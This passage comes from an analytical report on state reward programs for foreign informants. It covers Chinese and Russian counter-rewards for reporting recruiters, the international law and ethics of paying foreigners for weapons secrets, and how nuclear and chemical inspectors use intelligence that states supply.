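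That reply is sound for manufacturers, server builders and big distributors. It applies less well to the reseller's warehouse manager, who may know most about where the chips went. He can earn a large award only if his information leads back to a richer company that was also at fault. In early 2025 Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip. IAPS takes this as a sign that insiders are willing to come forward. The case also shows that at least one did so when no American export-control award was on offer, and a prosecution in Singapore would not by itself have led to one.

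The bill's protections are also of little use abroad. An employee fired for reporting can sue in an American court to get his job back and recover twice his lost pay, but an employer such as a Malaysian reseller with no American assets has little reason to obey the judgment. The Commerce Department must generally keep an informant's identity secret, but it may share it with foreign police under whatever assurances of confidentiality the Secretary considers appropriate.

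The United States has no practical way to make a foreign state laboratory pay a fine, so a researcher there could earn an award only by providing evidence against whoever sold or shipped the laboratory's chips. A serial number copied from one of the laboratory's servers might let BIS trace the machine to a distributor in Texas. If the distributor had known where the server was going, the researcher could claim a share of the fine. If a middleman had deceived the distributor and then disappeared, she would receive no award despite taking the same risk.

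## Chinese and Russian rewards for reporting foreign recruiters

China pays its citizens to report spies, so an employee in Shenzhen who copied a serial number for the Americans would have to hide it from coworkers. A *counter-reward* is a payment or pardon that a state offers its own people for reporting foreign recruitment. China offers both and publishes its scale of payments. Russia offers a pardon but does not seem to advertise cash.

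### What China pays

Beijing's state security bureau began paying for reports of espionage on 10 April 2017. Informants could report by telephone, by letter or in person and earn between 10,000 and 500,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $72,000), according to Xinhua's *Beijing to reward informants on spying* (2017). The maximum was nearly six times the city's average annual wage, which Arab News' *Beijing offers big bucks for foreign spy tip-offs* (2017) put at 85,000 yuan. The bureau received nearly 5,000 reports in the first year, according to a Japanese research bulletin, ARC WATCHING's *中国､報奨額200万円の密告奨励制度を新設* (2022).

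In June 2022 China's Ministry of State Security, which runs both spying abroad and counterintelligence at home, issued nationwide rules on rewards for reporting acts that endanger national security. The payment depends on how much the report helped to prevent, stop or punish the act. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre, translated the rules in full in *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その 2）* (2023).

| Informant's contribution | Payment in yuan | Approximate dollars |
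|---|---|---|
| Some | Up to 10,000 | Up to $1,500 |
| Important | 10,000 to 30,000 | $1,500 to $4,500 |
| Major | 30,000 to 100,000 | $4,500 to $15,000 |
| Exceptionally major | 100,000 or more | $15,000 or more |

The ministry can give a certificate instead of money. Some Chinese social media users joked that the price of a traitor had dropped from 500,000 yuan to 100,000 because there were now so many, according to CNN's *China offers $15,000 cash — or a ‘spiritual reward’ — for national security tip-offs* (2022).

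An informant earns a reward only if the report identifies a suspect or gives a specific lead, the ministry does not already have equally good information, and its investigation confirms the report. If several people separately report the same thing, only the first gets paid. Foreigners and residents of Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan can claim rewards, but security officers cannot. An anonymous informant must supply something that can later prove their identity.

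On paper, the Chinese reward is easier to rely on than an American one. Once the authorities have dealt with the offence, the local bureau has 30 working days to start the reward procedure, and officials who withhold a payment without good reason face discipline. Rewards for Justice sets no such deadline. However, the Chinese bureau decides how much a report contributed, and the rules do not mention an appeal.

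China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, also requires anyone who discovers spying to report it promptly. The ministry runs a 24-hour hotline, 12339, and a website with an English version.

More than 800 people have received national awards since 2019, according to the ministry's figures in Global Times' *More than 800 people honored for reporting activities endangering national security* (2026). They included fishermen who had pulled surveillance devices from the sea. The article also mentions a driver who saw his passenger secretly photographing a sensitive site, and a student who reported somebody selling state secrets. The fishermen, driver and student did not need inside knowledge of a weapons program.

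| | Rewards for Justice | Chinese national awards |
|---|---|---|
| People rewarded | Over 125 since 1984 | Over 800 since 2019 |
| People per year | About 3 | About 100 |
| Size of reward | About $2 million on average | A certificate, or a sum on the scale above |
| Likely recipient | Someone close to the target | Someone who noticed something odd |

If all 800 recipients had received 100,000 yuan, China would have spent about $12 million, less than half of the $30 million that the United States paid for information on Saddam Hussein's two sons. The total could be higher because the top grade has no ceiling, and local bureaus may pay people whom the national total leaves out. China gets many people to watch for spies by advertising the payments widely, but it makes only 100 awards a year in a country of 1.4 billion people.

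### The scientist who told his employer

With scientists, China relies more on supervision than on cash rewards. Under rules from 2021, the ministry draws up a list of organisations that need special protection. These organisations must vet staff before giving them secret work, brief them before they travel abroad and interview them when they return. Universities and research institutes must also brief and interview the staff they send overseas.

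In June 2026 the ministry published the case of a scientist whose example it presumably wanted other scientists to follow. Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026) describes how the man, surnamed Zhang, worked on a classified project during his doctorate and then took a research post at a foreign university. There he met a man called Bu, who said he managed projects for an investment consultancy. Bu took him to dinner, gave him presents, paid for trips and hired him as an adviser.

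Bu's questions were academic at first. When Bu learned that Zhang was going to join a defence institute in China, he introduced a colleague, and the two began asking about secret projects. Zhang told them some of what he had learned as a student. After he came home, they asked about the core components of a piece of equipment, and he became suspicious and stopped cooperating. He later told his employer about the contact at a routine interview, and the employer told the security authorities, who concluded that both men worked for a foreign intelligence service.

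The ministry decided not to prosecute Zhang because, it said, he had come forward voluntarily, had not known who the men were, had cut off contact and had done no serious harm. Chinese law lets the authorities drop a case against someone whom foreigners tricked into spying abroad, if that person promptly gives a truthful account and shows remorse. Zhang does not appear to have received any money, but he avoided prison, which is worth far more than 100,000 yuan to a scientist who has already disclosed too much.

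The ministry also publicises the punishment of people who keep working for foreign recruiters. In November 2026 state media reported that a court had sentenced an official to death for passing secrets to a foreign service in return for monthly payments, according to CBS News' *Chinese official sentenced to death for spying and leaking "top secret" information* (2026). Jagran (2026), a Hindi news site, reported that the payments totalled more than $150,000 for over 100 reports. Rewards for Justice has paid each recipient, on average, more than ten times that total.

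Other warnings in 2026 concerned people with much less access. In Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026), the ministry said foreign agencies were hiring people online to photograph equipment at military and technology exhibitions. It said the layout of a circuit board at an electronics show could reveal how well a system resists jamming. Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases involving online romance* (2026) describes another of the ministry's cases, in which someone posing as a photographer paid an unemployed man 500 yuan ($70) a job to photograph military sites.

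The campaign also covers companies. In September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened to use the Counter-Espionage Law against American spying on Chinese firms, according to China Daily's *China firmly against US espionage activities* (2026). A clerk in Shenzhen who sent the Americans his employer's chip invoices would be an obvious target.

### Russia's pardon and its treason cases

A note to Article 275 of Russia's Criminal Code, on treason, frees a person from liability if he reports voluntarily and in time, or otherwise helps to prevent further damage to the country, and has committed no other crime. A Russian engineer who had given a foreign officer one document could therefore report it to the FSB, the domestic security service, and in principle avoid prosecution. The difficulty is that investigators and judges decide what counts as "in time".

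In July 2022, five months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia added Article 275.1, on confidential cooperation with foreigners, to its criminal code. The article punishes citizens who set up or maintain secret relations with a foreign state or a foreign or international organisation to help it act against Russia's security. The maximum sentence is eight years. Prosecutors do not have to show that the accused handed over a secret, so an engineer who had only agreed to talk could be guilty.

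Courts seldom use the new article on confidential cooperation. First Department, a Russian human rights project, counted 186 verdicts for treason and related offences between July and September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026). The courts convicted at least 203 people, 183 of them for treason, 12 for espionage, 5 for assisting an enemy and only 3 for confidential cooperation. Military courts issued almost half the verdicts.

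| Period | Verdicts | People convicted |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 458 | 478 |
| January to September 2026 | 459 | 487 |

The 2025 total was a record for modern Russia, and the nine-month total for 2026 had already passed it. Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Russian service, reported in 2026 that the FSB had opened more than 1,500 such cases since the invasion.

These numbers don't measure how many spies there are. The war gives Ukraine a reason to recruit Russians and the FSB a reason to find traitors. Prosecutors may also be changing the charges they bring. The Insider's *FSB-linked charges appear in 67% of Russia's political cases in 2026* (2026) describes research by the human rights group Memorial, which found that prosecutions over speech had fallen while other cases handled by the FSB had risen, leaving the overall level of repression much the same.

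### Recruiters who work for the FSB

The FSB also makes people afraid to answer foreign offers by posing as foreign recruiters. Memorial's *Fraudsters from the FSB* (2025) analysed 33 criminal cases in which entrapment was very likely. Most were FSB operations, and in more than half of them officers worked entirely online.

A man calling himself Andrei, supposedly a Ukrainian security officer, wrote to Valeria Zotova, a warehouse worker in Yaroslavl, and offered her $2,000 to burn down a local government office. She planned to cheat him by posing for photographs with petrol bombs and leaving the building alone, but police arrested her before she could. A supposed Ukrainian soldier asked another woman, Veronika Netunaeva, for information about a hydroelectric station. She sent photographs and coordinates but refused his money, and later told the court that she had suspected a trap. Both women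 received six-year sentences. The two recruiters had used the same telephone number, but neither the investigators nor the courts tried to find out whose it was.

In March 2026 the FSB's Sverdlovsk branch admitted to a similar operation, in which it advertised "easy money" on Telegram and then asked people who replied to commit sabotage (Meduza, *The FSB ran ads offering Russians quick cash to commit sabotage*, 2026). The branch called this a social experiment. In a few hours 28,000 people saw the posts, and 176 of them, about 0.6 percent, started the chatbot behind the posts.

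These cases concerned sabotage and the war, and none involved a weapons scientist answering an American reward offer. But a scientist who reads such an offer, like Zotova, cannot easily tell whether it is genuine. Memorial also reports that Russian services set up fake websites and Telegram accounts for a Ukrainian army unit, and that they can probably read messages sent to some Ukrainian Telegram channels, which is a reason to doubt that Telegram is a safe way to contact Rewards for Justice. The FSB protects itself without paying anyone if a few insiders assume that every offer is a trap.

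Russia has occasionally been lenient. Two men from Borzya, in Siberia, received only an official warning after inventing stories about troops and missiles to sell to the CIA, according to The Moscow Times' *Two Russians Cautioned After 'Selling' Fake State Secrets to CIA*. One of them wrote to the CIA in 2015 and received a reply. Because the information was false, Russia lost nothing, and the CIA had one more reason to distrust Russian volunteers.

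### An insider and his colleague in Shenzhen

Suppose an accountant works for a Shenzhen electronics company that secretly sells American-made parts to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. He knows which bank account receives the money. While travelling, he sees a State Department offer of up to $15 million for information that helps disrupt the Guards' finances.

China's counter-reward is of little use to him at this point. Nobody has approached him, so he has no recruiter to report, and the 2022 rules pay only for reports with an identifiable suspect or a specific lead. The rules are much better suited to cases like Zhang's, where a foreigner had a name and a business card, than to a public advertisement.

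A Chinese employee who sends an account number to the American rewards program may wait years for an American agency to nominate him for the reward. Meanwhile, a woman in his department who notices him photographing payment records can report him by telephone. If the ministry confirms her suspicion, she might receive 30,000 to 100,000 yuan, perhaps a few months' pay. She also removes the danger that investigators will later ask why she kept quiet. To earn the American money herself, she would have to take the same risk he did.

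The reward for reporting an insider is small, but many colleagues may be in a position to report him. In an invented example, 20 colleagues could notice something, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports him is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If the counter-reward and the publicity around it raise each person's chance to 4 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent. Raising the American maximum to $20 million would not lower that figure. A government can therefore get more from slightly influencing many observers than from making a large offer to one insider.

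Delay also increases his risk. If he loses his nerve and confesses, the authorities may treat him leniently, but only if he does so before she reports him. Each month he waits for the Americans gives her more time to report him. Russia's note puts him under the same time pressure, but doesn't offer her a payment.

The counter-reward is limited because an insider who works alone, takes no photographs and sends one message during a foreign holiday gives his colleagues nothing to report. China tries to address this with briefings and interviews around foreign travel, where he would have to lie to an official in person to hide the contact.

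### False reports and fear of foreigners

A cash reward for reporting spies also gives people a reason to report a rival or an unpopular neighbour. Beijing's 2017 scheme tolerated some unfounded reports, as Udayavani noted, but punished people who deliberately lied. The 2022 rules provide for criminal charges against anyone who frames another person and require false informants to return any reward. They also forbid security officers to forge reports or to pass official leads to friends who could claim the reward.

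Most reports probably produce nothing useful. Even if all 800 national awards had gone to people who reported in Beijing in that first year, more than four in five of the nearly 5,000 reports would have gone unrewarded. Each unrewarded report may still have caused somebody trouble, if only an awkward interview. China does not publish how many people the ministry investigates and clears.

The schemes affect people who have nothing to do with weapons. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported that the ministry's reporting website listed certain meetings as potentially suspicious that year, including a foreigner's meeting with anyone in China strongly suspected of endangering state security. Commentators told Radio Free Asia's *China* (2017) that the Beijing rewards put foreign journalists and charity workers at risk of detention. According to CNN, nationalists call some Chinese commentators "walking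 500k", after the top Beijing reward, and report their accounts to the censors.

Scientists also have reason to be careful about foreign contacts. Interviews after foreign trips may expose a recruiter, as in Zhang's case, but they also give physicists a reason to skip conferences. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *FSB counterintelligence and collaboration with Russian research institutions* reports that in Russia the FSB tries to recruit academics who meet foreign diplomats, and warns Western institutions that the FSB will probably learn of such contacts.

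When the ministry called in August 2023 for all of Chinese society to help fight spies, the State Department said this was a major concern and pointed to the risk of arbitrary arrest. That risk is real, but the criticism was awkward because the State Department was itself advertising for foreign informants, and American law also rewards people who report spies. The ministry replied that countries everywhere pass laws against espionage.

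### How far to trust the published cases

Almost everything known about China's successes comes from the ministry. Its articles usually give a surname, leave out the foreign service and do not name the court. Zhang may be a real scientist, a composite of several or an invention. In each case, the story would serve its purpose of persuading other scientists that they can confess safely. The ministry has no reason to publish a case in which a scientist confessed and went to prison anyway. Without such cases, outsiders cannot estimate how often confessing keeps a scientist out of prison.

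In Russia even a conviction is weak evidence. Team 29 (2018), a group of Russian lawyers, found that fewer than 1 percent of criminal cases ended in acquittal or with the defendant cleared, and that over 90 percent of cases reaching court included an admission of guilt. These figures cover all crimes, not just treason. Treason trials are mostly closed, so outsiders can rarely check the evidence. If the FSB supplied the recruiter, the offer and the witness, foreign governments can't learn from a guilty verdict how many Russians are willing to work for them.

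## Whether paying foreigners to reveal state secrets is lawful

An Iranian engineer who sends the State Department the address of a centrifuge workshop commits a serious crime in Iran. The officials who invited him to send it break no American law, because Congress authorised the rewards. That leaves open whether the United States has breached an obligation to Iran under international law, and whether it was right to tempt him.

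Convicting the engineer would not settle the legal question between the two states. Chesterman (2006) points out in *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War* that most states spy, so a state that prosecutes a spy may only be trying to protect its information or make it harder to collect. In 1975 a lawyer for the CIA's director told Congress that espionage was "nothing but the violation of someone else's laws".

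A state's espionage laws can also apply to people who pay for its secrets. Under the standard American restatement of foreign relations law, which Chesterman quotes, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad against its security, such as espionage. Iran could therefore charge a State Department official with soliciting its secrets, though it would have to arrest him to enforce the charge.

### The argument that an offer is unlawful intervention

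Customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it, forbids one state to intervene in another's affairs. The International Court of Justice set out the test in its 1986 judgment on American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Someone who wanted to apply that judgment to reward offers could argue as follows:

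1. A state may not coerce another state over matters that the other may decide freely.
2. Each state may decide freely what to keep secret about its weapons.
3. A state that pays foreign scientists to reveal those secrets interferes with that decision.
4. The payment is a form of coercion.
5. The offer is therefore unlawful.

The first premise is the Court's own rule that coercion is the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. The judgment also gives some support for the idea that money can be enough for intervention, because the Court held that funding the contras was intervention even though it was not a use of force. But the contras were an armed force fighting their government, unlike an engineer who sells an address.

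The second premise is weaker for Iran than for Russia or China. Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, explains that the rule protects only the choices that international law leaves to a state. Iran has promised to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA, so it is not free to hide a stock of uranium from inspectors, but it is free to decide who works at a laboratory and whether to publish their names. The November 2026 offer asked about both material and people, and Iran could object more convincingly to the request about people.

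Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Milanovic distinguishes two meanings of coercion. In the first, a state makes a demand and threatens or inflicts harm to make another state comply. A reward offer does not fit this meaning, because it makes no demand of Iran's government. In the second, a state takes away another state's ability to carry out its own choices, perhaps without the victim noticing, as when hackers interfere with an election.

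A tip might count as coercion in the second sense if Iran's choice was to keep a workshop secret, which it can no longer do, but not if its choice was to build centrifuges, which it can still do. Describing the choice as one of secrecy is too broad, because it would make all successful spying coercive, including satellite photography, which states accept.

Buchan (2015), in *Cyber espionage and international law*, argued that stealing data by computer is inherently coercive because it compromises a state's political integrity. Even if he was right, an offer of money is a weaker case of coercion because the engineer can ignore it. Milanovic adds that pressure on individuals falls outside the rule unless a state uses it to coerce another state indirectly.

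An ordinary reward offer therefore probably isn't unlawful intervention. An offer meant to spread suspicion would be harder to defend. If the United States advertised mainly so that Iran would suspend its own physicists, it would be trying to reduce Iran's ability to run its program, which is close to Milanovic's second meaning. Iran would struggle to prove that motive, and its own security service would be suspending the physicists.

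### Where the paying state acts

A state can breach another's sovereignty without coercing it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the world court of the time held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another's territory without permission. Navarrete and Buchan (2019) argue in *Out of the Legal Wilderness* that this rule covers sending agents abroad to collect secrets. They cite a 2008 decision in which a Canadian court refused the country's intelligence service a warrant for intrusive spying abroad, partly because the spying would infringe other states' sovereignty.

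The State Department can run most of a reward offer from within the United States. The table applies the sovereignty rule to each step of a hypothetical case in which Iran has not consented.

| What the United States does | Where it acts | Breach of sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the offer on X | United States | Probably not |
| Receives a workshop's address from an engineer | United States | Probably not |
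| Tells him to go back and photograph the machines | Iran, through him | Probably |
| Sends an officer to pay him in Tehran | Iran | Yes, on Navarrete and Buchan's view |
| Sends an officer to pay him in Istanbul | Turkey | Probably, unless Turkey agrees |

When the engineer chooses to write, he acts as a private person. The legal position changes if an American officer then gives him instructions, because he is arguably now working for the United States, and a state can be responsible for private people who act on its behalf. A single reply on Signal containing instructions can thus turn a public reward offer into ordinary spying on foreign soil.

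Lawyers disagree more about spying by computer. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a state could copy data from a foreign server without breaking international law. Britain goes further and denies that any separate sovereignty rule applies to cyber operations, though Milanovic calls it isolated in that position. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues that a recent African Union statement has made it very difficult to defend remote spying as lawful.

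A reward offer should be lawful on any of these views because the United States doesn't enter a computer in Iran. The engineer, who already has access to the data, takes it. Navarrete and Buchan also note that a state doesn't breach another's sovereignty merely by learning its secrets, so it may listen to foreign radio signals from its own territory.

Rewards for information about named people raise a different problem, because each state has the sole right to do police work on its own territory. When the State Department asks people in Russia to report where a GRU officer is, it is gathering information there that could help American prosecutors. The jurist F. A. Mann wrote in 1964 that a state may not send police to make enquiries in another country or let informers operate there. The United States has sent nobody, and people everywhere write to foreign police unprompted. But letters about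 the officer are hard to describe as unsolicited, because the State Department has advertised $10 million for the information.

### Embassies and local law

Diplomats have stricter duties. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, they must respect the laws of the country where they serve and may gather information there only by "lawful means". Rewards for Justice has invited tips through embassy security officers. An officer in Beijing who accepts a Chinese engineer's secret drawings is probably helping to break Chinese law.

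Navarrete and Buchan conclude that a diplomat who spies puts his state in breach of the convention. Chesterman calls this untenable because it would turn almost any local offence by a diplomat into a violation of international law. His objection isn't decisive, since an unpaid parking fine could be a breach that nobody bothers to pursue. The convention also forbids diplomats to interfere in the host country's internal affairs, with no mention of coercion. In 1985 Liberia expelled the whole Soviet mission for spying, which it called "gross interference".

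The host usually responds by expelling the diplomat, which it can do without giving a reason. In 1971 Britain expelled 105 Soviet intelligence officers at once. The United States could avoid this dispute by keeping its embassies out of the rewards program and taking tips online, as it already does for Iran. But an informant who cannot safely use the internet might then have no way to report.

### Lawful, unlawful or unregulated

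Scholars have long disagreed about peacetime spying as a whole, and three of their positions lead to different conclusions about rewards.

One view is that spying is lawful by custom because almost every state does it, and this practice has created an exception to rules such as sovereignty. Chesterman quotes three American scholars who wrote in 1973 of a "deep but reluctant admission of the lawfulness" of intelligence gathering within certain limits. If they were right, the United States could pay an informant in Tehran without breaching Iran's sovereignty.

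Quincy Wright, an American professor of international law, argued in 1962 that a state violates international law whenever its agents enter another state's territory in breach of local law. Even this strict view does not rule out a reward offer posted in Washington, because no agent crosses a border.

Baker (2003) argues in *Tolerance of International Espionage* that international law neither endorses nor prohibits espionage, and that states tolerate it because it helps them check whether others are keeping their agreements. He also suggests that espionage may be part of self-defence, since a state cannot prepare for an attack it does not know about. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when CIA informants' reports helped American spy planes find Soviet missile sites.

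Baker's self-defence argument gives the Iran offer limited support. He notes that spying has a better claim to be lawful when it supports defensive policies, but by November 2026 the United States had been bombing Iran for much of the year. His verification argument supports the offer better, because inspectors had lost track of Iran's uranium. However, he concedes that arms control treaties approve monitoring by technical means such as satellites but do not specifically approve human spying.

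Navarrete and Buchan reject the supposed customary exception. To create custom, states must act openly and in the belief that the law allows what they do, but they spy in secret and avoid defending their spying in legal terms. For example, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, the United States first said it had lost a weather plane, then admitted the flight and justified it by the danger of surprise attack. It did not protest against the shootdown or the pilot's trial.

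Reward offers could meet part of Navarrete and Buchan's test because they are public and rest on a published statute. If many states made such offers and defended them as a legal right, they could in time establish a custom, which secret spying cannot do. So far the State Department has explained the Iran offer by citing the danger of Iran's program, which is a policy reason rather than a legal one.

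*International Law and Intelligence Collection* (Forcese, 2011) probably offers the most useful approach, in which legality depends on where and how a state spies. So the legality of posting a reward in Washington can differ from that of paying it in Tehran.

### What governments have said about the offers

In a November 2026 letter, Iran reportedly accused the United States of violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That legal argument seems weak, because the treaty protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and advertising for information does not stop Iran from running a reactor. Iran could make a better case by objecting to how the United States uses the information, especially if it bombs sites that informants name.

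Taiwan objected to the Guangzhou notice for a different reason, saying that China had no jurisdiction. China can hardly argue that every bounty for a foreign officer is unlawful, since its own police have offered them.

Among those who pay, the US Treasury has come closest to recognising the problem. Its bureau FinCEN feared that awards to foreign officials would look like interference. That is a diplomatic concern, and the Treasury did not say that such payments were illegal. But it is awkward that the State Department invites information from people whom the Treasury thinks it wiser not to pay.

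### Paying for information during a war

The American position on information is stronger in wartime. Article 24 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, the basic treaty rules on land warfare, allows states to take the measures necessary to obtain information about the enemy. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius had written that the law of nations "beyond doubt" permitted sending spies in war. According to the US Army's 1956 field manual, which Chesterman quotes, states punish spies to make spying dangerous and ineffective, not because it violates the laws of war.

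Article 23 sets two limits. A state may not kill or wound enemies treacherously, so it could not pay an Iranian guard to murder his general, though it could pay him for a map of the base. It also may not compel enemy citizens to take part in military operations against their own country. A $20 million offer does not compel anyone, even if it is very hard to refuse.

The same body of law gives the informant little protection. A soldier who spies, rejoins his own army and is later captured is a prisoner of war, and his captors cannot punish him for the earlier spying. This rule does not cover an Iranian engineer, who has no foreign army to rejoin. If he reached the United States and later went home, Iran could still try him for treason, as it did Shahram Amiri in peacetime. The United States may lawfully ask for his information, and Iran may lawfully prosecute him for sending it, although human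 rights law limits how Iran can try and punish him.

#### A price on an enemy's head

*'Wanted Dead or Alive'* (Bicknell, 2023) traces a separate rule, on rewards for people, to the Lieber Code, which the US government issued to its army in 1863, during the Civil War. Article 148 forbade either side to declare an enemy an outlaw whom any captor could kill without trial, and condemned "offers of rewards for the assassination of enemies". The Confederacy had outlawed several Union generals, partly for recruiting and arming black soldiers.

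Britain's current military manual forbids putting a price on an enemy's head or offering a reward for him "dead or alive", but it permits a reward for capturing him unharmed. The US manual also prohibits "dead or alive" rewards. Bicknell found no such ban in any treaty, and the 161 customary rules that the Red Cross identified in 2005 do not include one. The rule is therefore firm US military policy, but its status in international law is uncertain.

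The Iran offer includes no request to kill a scientist, so it does not break the rule as written in the manuals. But a tip about a physicist's movements could help someone kill him, as Iran has complained. Many lawyers regard weapons scientists as civilians whom an enemy may not attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. If the United States used a tip to kill one, the killing would be the main violation, and the reward would be evidence of how the scientist was found.

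The case of Saddam Hussein's sons is different because one of them, Qusay, commanded troops, and soldiers may generally attack enemy commanders. The United States paid the informant $30 million for an address, and the soldiers decided how to use it. But if paying only for a location were always lawful, a government could evade the ban entirely, since nearly every killing requires knowing where the target is.

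This rule does not currently cover American offers for GRU and FSB officers, because the United States is not at war with Russia. If it were, the Chinese model would be easier to defend than the American one. The Guangzhou police offered money for the capture of 20 people, which the British manual would allow if nobody harmed them, while the American hacking clause offers money for a location without requiring an arrest. The State Department could reduce the difficulty by stating that it wants officers' locations only to arrest them, and by no longer asking about Iranian scientists' movements.

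### Is it wrong to tempt someone into treason?

Some informants betray only their employers. An American reward is easy to justify for a shipping clerk in Singapore who helps enforce her own country's rules. It is harder to justify for an engineer whose country regards his informing as treason and is at war with the government that pays him.

Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist whose *Law of Nations* appeared in 1758, thought it dishonourable to entice an enemy's subjects to betray their country, because it meant inviting them to commit a crime. He allowed that a state might be excused for doing so in a very just war to save itself from ruin. He saw less wrong in accepting a traitor's unprompted offer.

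By that standard, a secure address where foreigners can send information is easier to defend than an advertisement for $20 million. It can be difficult to tell whether a particular person came forward because of the address or the money. One engineer may have wanted to report the workshop for years and lacked only a safe way to do it, while another may never have considered it until he saw the sum. The larger the reward, the more likely that the money persuaded the informant.

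Immanuel Kant was stricter, listing incitement to treason in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) with assassination and poisoning as methods that no state should use even in war, because they destroy the trust that enemies need to make peace. Iran cited the offer when it refused inspections, which gives his argument some support. But Iran was already refusing them, so the offer can have destroyed only part of whatever trust was left.

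The philosopher Cécile Fabre defends a more permissive view in her 2022 book *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*. She argues that a state may spy, and may recruit foreigners to help it, when this is necessary to protect people's basic rights and does not disproportionately harm innocent people. On this argument, an engineer need not stay loyal to a program that unjustly threatens other people's lives, and the United States may encourage him to speak.

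Fabre's answer to Kant is persuasive when the secret concerns a serious wrong, because a ban on inciting treason would protect secret plans for a massacre as fully as secret plans for a lawful defence. Her argument is harder to apply when the informant doesn't know what the buyer will do. The engineer has to judge whether the Americans will pass the address to inspectors, use it in negotiations or bomb the workshop with his colleagues inside. The State Department has not told him, and he cannot take the information back.

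In *Espionage Ethics and Law*, Fabre replied to critics that she had little to say about how intelligence officers should apply her principles. The international lawyer Steven Ratner, who responded to her book, sees a gap between ethical theory and practice, according to Michigan Law.

### What the payer owes its informants

The usual defence of paying people to take risks is that they agreed to it. An adult may accept danger for money, or because he thinks his government is doing something terrible, but he can agree only to risks he understands. American intelligence may know much better than an Iranian informant does whether Iran can identify people who use Telegram. If it knows that a channel is unsafe, it should stop advertising that channel. It could also tell people in Iran to wait until they are abroad before making contact.

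*Bungee Jumping off the Moral Highground*, an essay on the ethics of espionage, says that intelligence officers must treat people as ends in themselves and not merely as a means. This principle should at least rule out a reward program asking an engineer for a second photograph when the first was enough. It also suggests that the program owes something to people whose tips prove useless.

Suppose 50 Iranian engineers answer the offer. Iran catches five, and the United States pays two. If the State Department thinks it has duties only to the people it rewards, it will protect only those two, and perhaps none of the five Iran catches. All 50 took the risk that the advertisement invited, so the duty to hide their identities and warn them of danger should cover them all.

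An informant's consent cannot justify harm to people who never answered the offer. Iran might arrest a physicist because a colleague sent a message, or because an investigator wrongly believes the physicist sent one. The United States cannot prevent that, but it can consider the risk to such people when deciding whether to make an offer and how broadly to word it. Governments could also promise by treaty not to punish people who report violations, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no such promise.

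## What happens when one state's purchased intelligence reaches international inspectors

If an Iranian engineer sold the State Department the address of a centrifuge workshop, the United States could pass it to the IAEA. A visit by inspectors would persuade other countries more than an American assertion would. But the agency would first have to decide what to do with an unnamed person's accusation, supplied by a government at war with the accused country.

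### How the IAEA uses information about other states

*Third-party information* is information about a state that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives from another state, an organisation or an individual. The agency gets most of its information from the inspected states and its own inspectors, according to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). States send it about 700,000 nuclear accounting entries a year, but only around 150 reports of refused attempts to buy nuclear goods. In 1991 the secretariat told the agency's board that it was using information that governments collected "through national means", a phrase that could include spying.

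Although this share is small, Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, argued that third-party information lay behind almost every decision in which the board found a state in breach of its inspection agreement.

The engineer could write to the agency directly, since individuals can supply information too. The agency would not pay him or find him a new home, because it accepts such information only on a voluntary basis. A state's reward can therefore produce leads that the agency cannot buy.

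Agency staff check whether claims are credible and have rejected some. If they pursue a claim, they always approach the accused state first. This is fair to Iran but endangers the engineer, because Iranian investigators can tell from a question about one workshop that somebody has revealed it.

A state that gives intelligence to inspectors usually wants to hide how it got the information. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) explained that a government may degrade its photographs before handing them over, which makes them harder to authenticate. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), former IAEA official Tariq Rauf said that suppliers often insist on anonymity, so the agency has to find additional evidence before it can go further. The accused state can then call the information a forgery and demand the originals, which the agency may not have.

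Russia complained that the agency's inspections were becoming "intelligence-driven". In 2012 this grew into a disagreement over plans to tailor inspections to each state, which the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Lexical History of the State-level Concept* (2020) calls heated. That November, officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a supposed Iranian document on nuclear explosions to the Associated Press. Hibbs reported speculation in Vienna that the leakers wanted to prevent negotiations with Tehran. Iran's ambassador used the episode to accuse Western states of trying to turn inspections into spying.

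### A chemical weapons inspection that needs a named accuser

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a stronger way to test a tip. Under Article IX, a member can ask for clarification of another member's conduct or request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The treaty's inspection annex, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires the director-general of the treaty's inspection body to send a team as soon as possible.

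The accused state has no right to refuse the inspection. The treaty's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of the Council's members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

By 2021 no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty in its early years but never requested one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested one in April 2018 instead of joining air strikes on Syria.

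The treaty requires the accuser to identify itself and supply the information behind its concern, which could expose an informant. If inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the accused state had moved the weapons, the accuser would look foolish, and its rival might demand an inspection in return. These risks probably explain why governments have preferred to make accusations without requesting inspections. States that give information to the IAEA can avoid much of this exposure, but the agency has less power to insist on a visit.

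### Hussein Kamel and the Iraqi weapons inspectors

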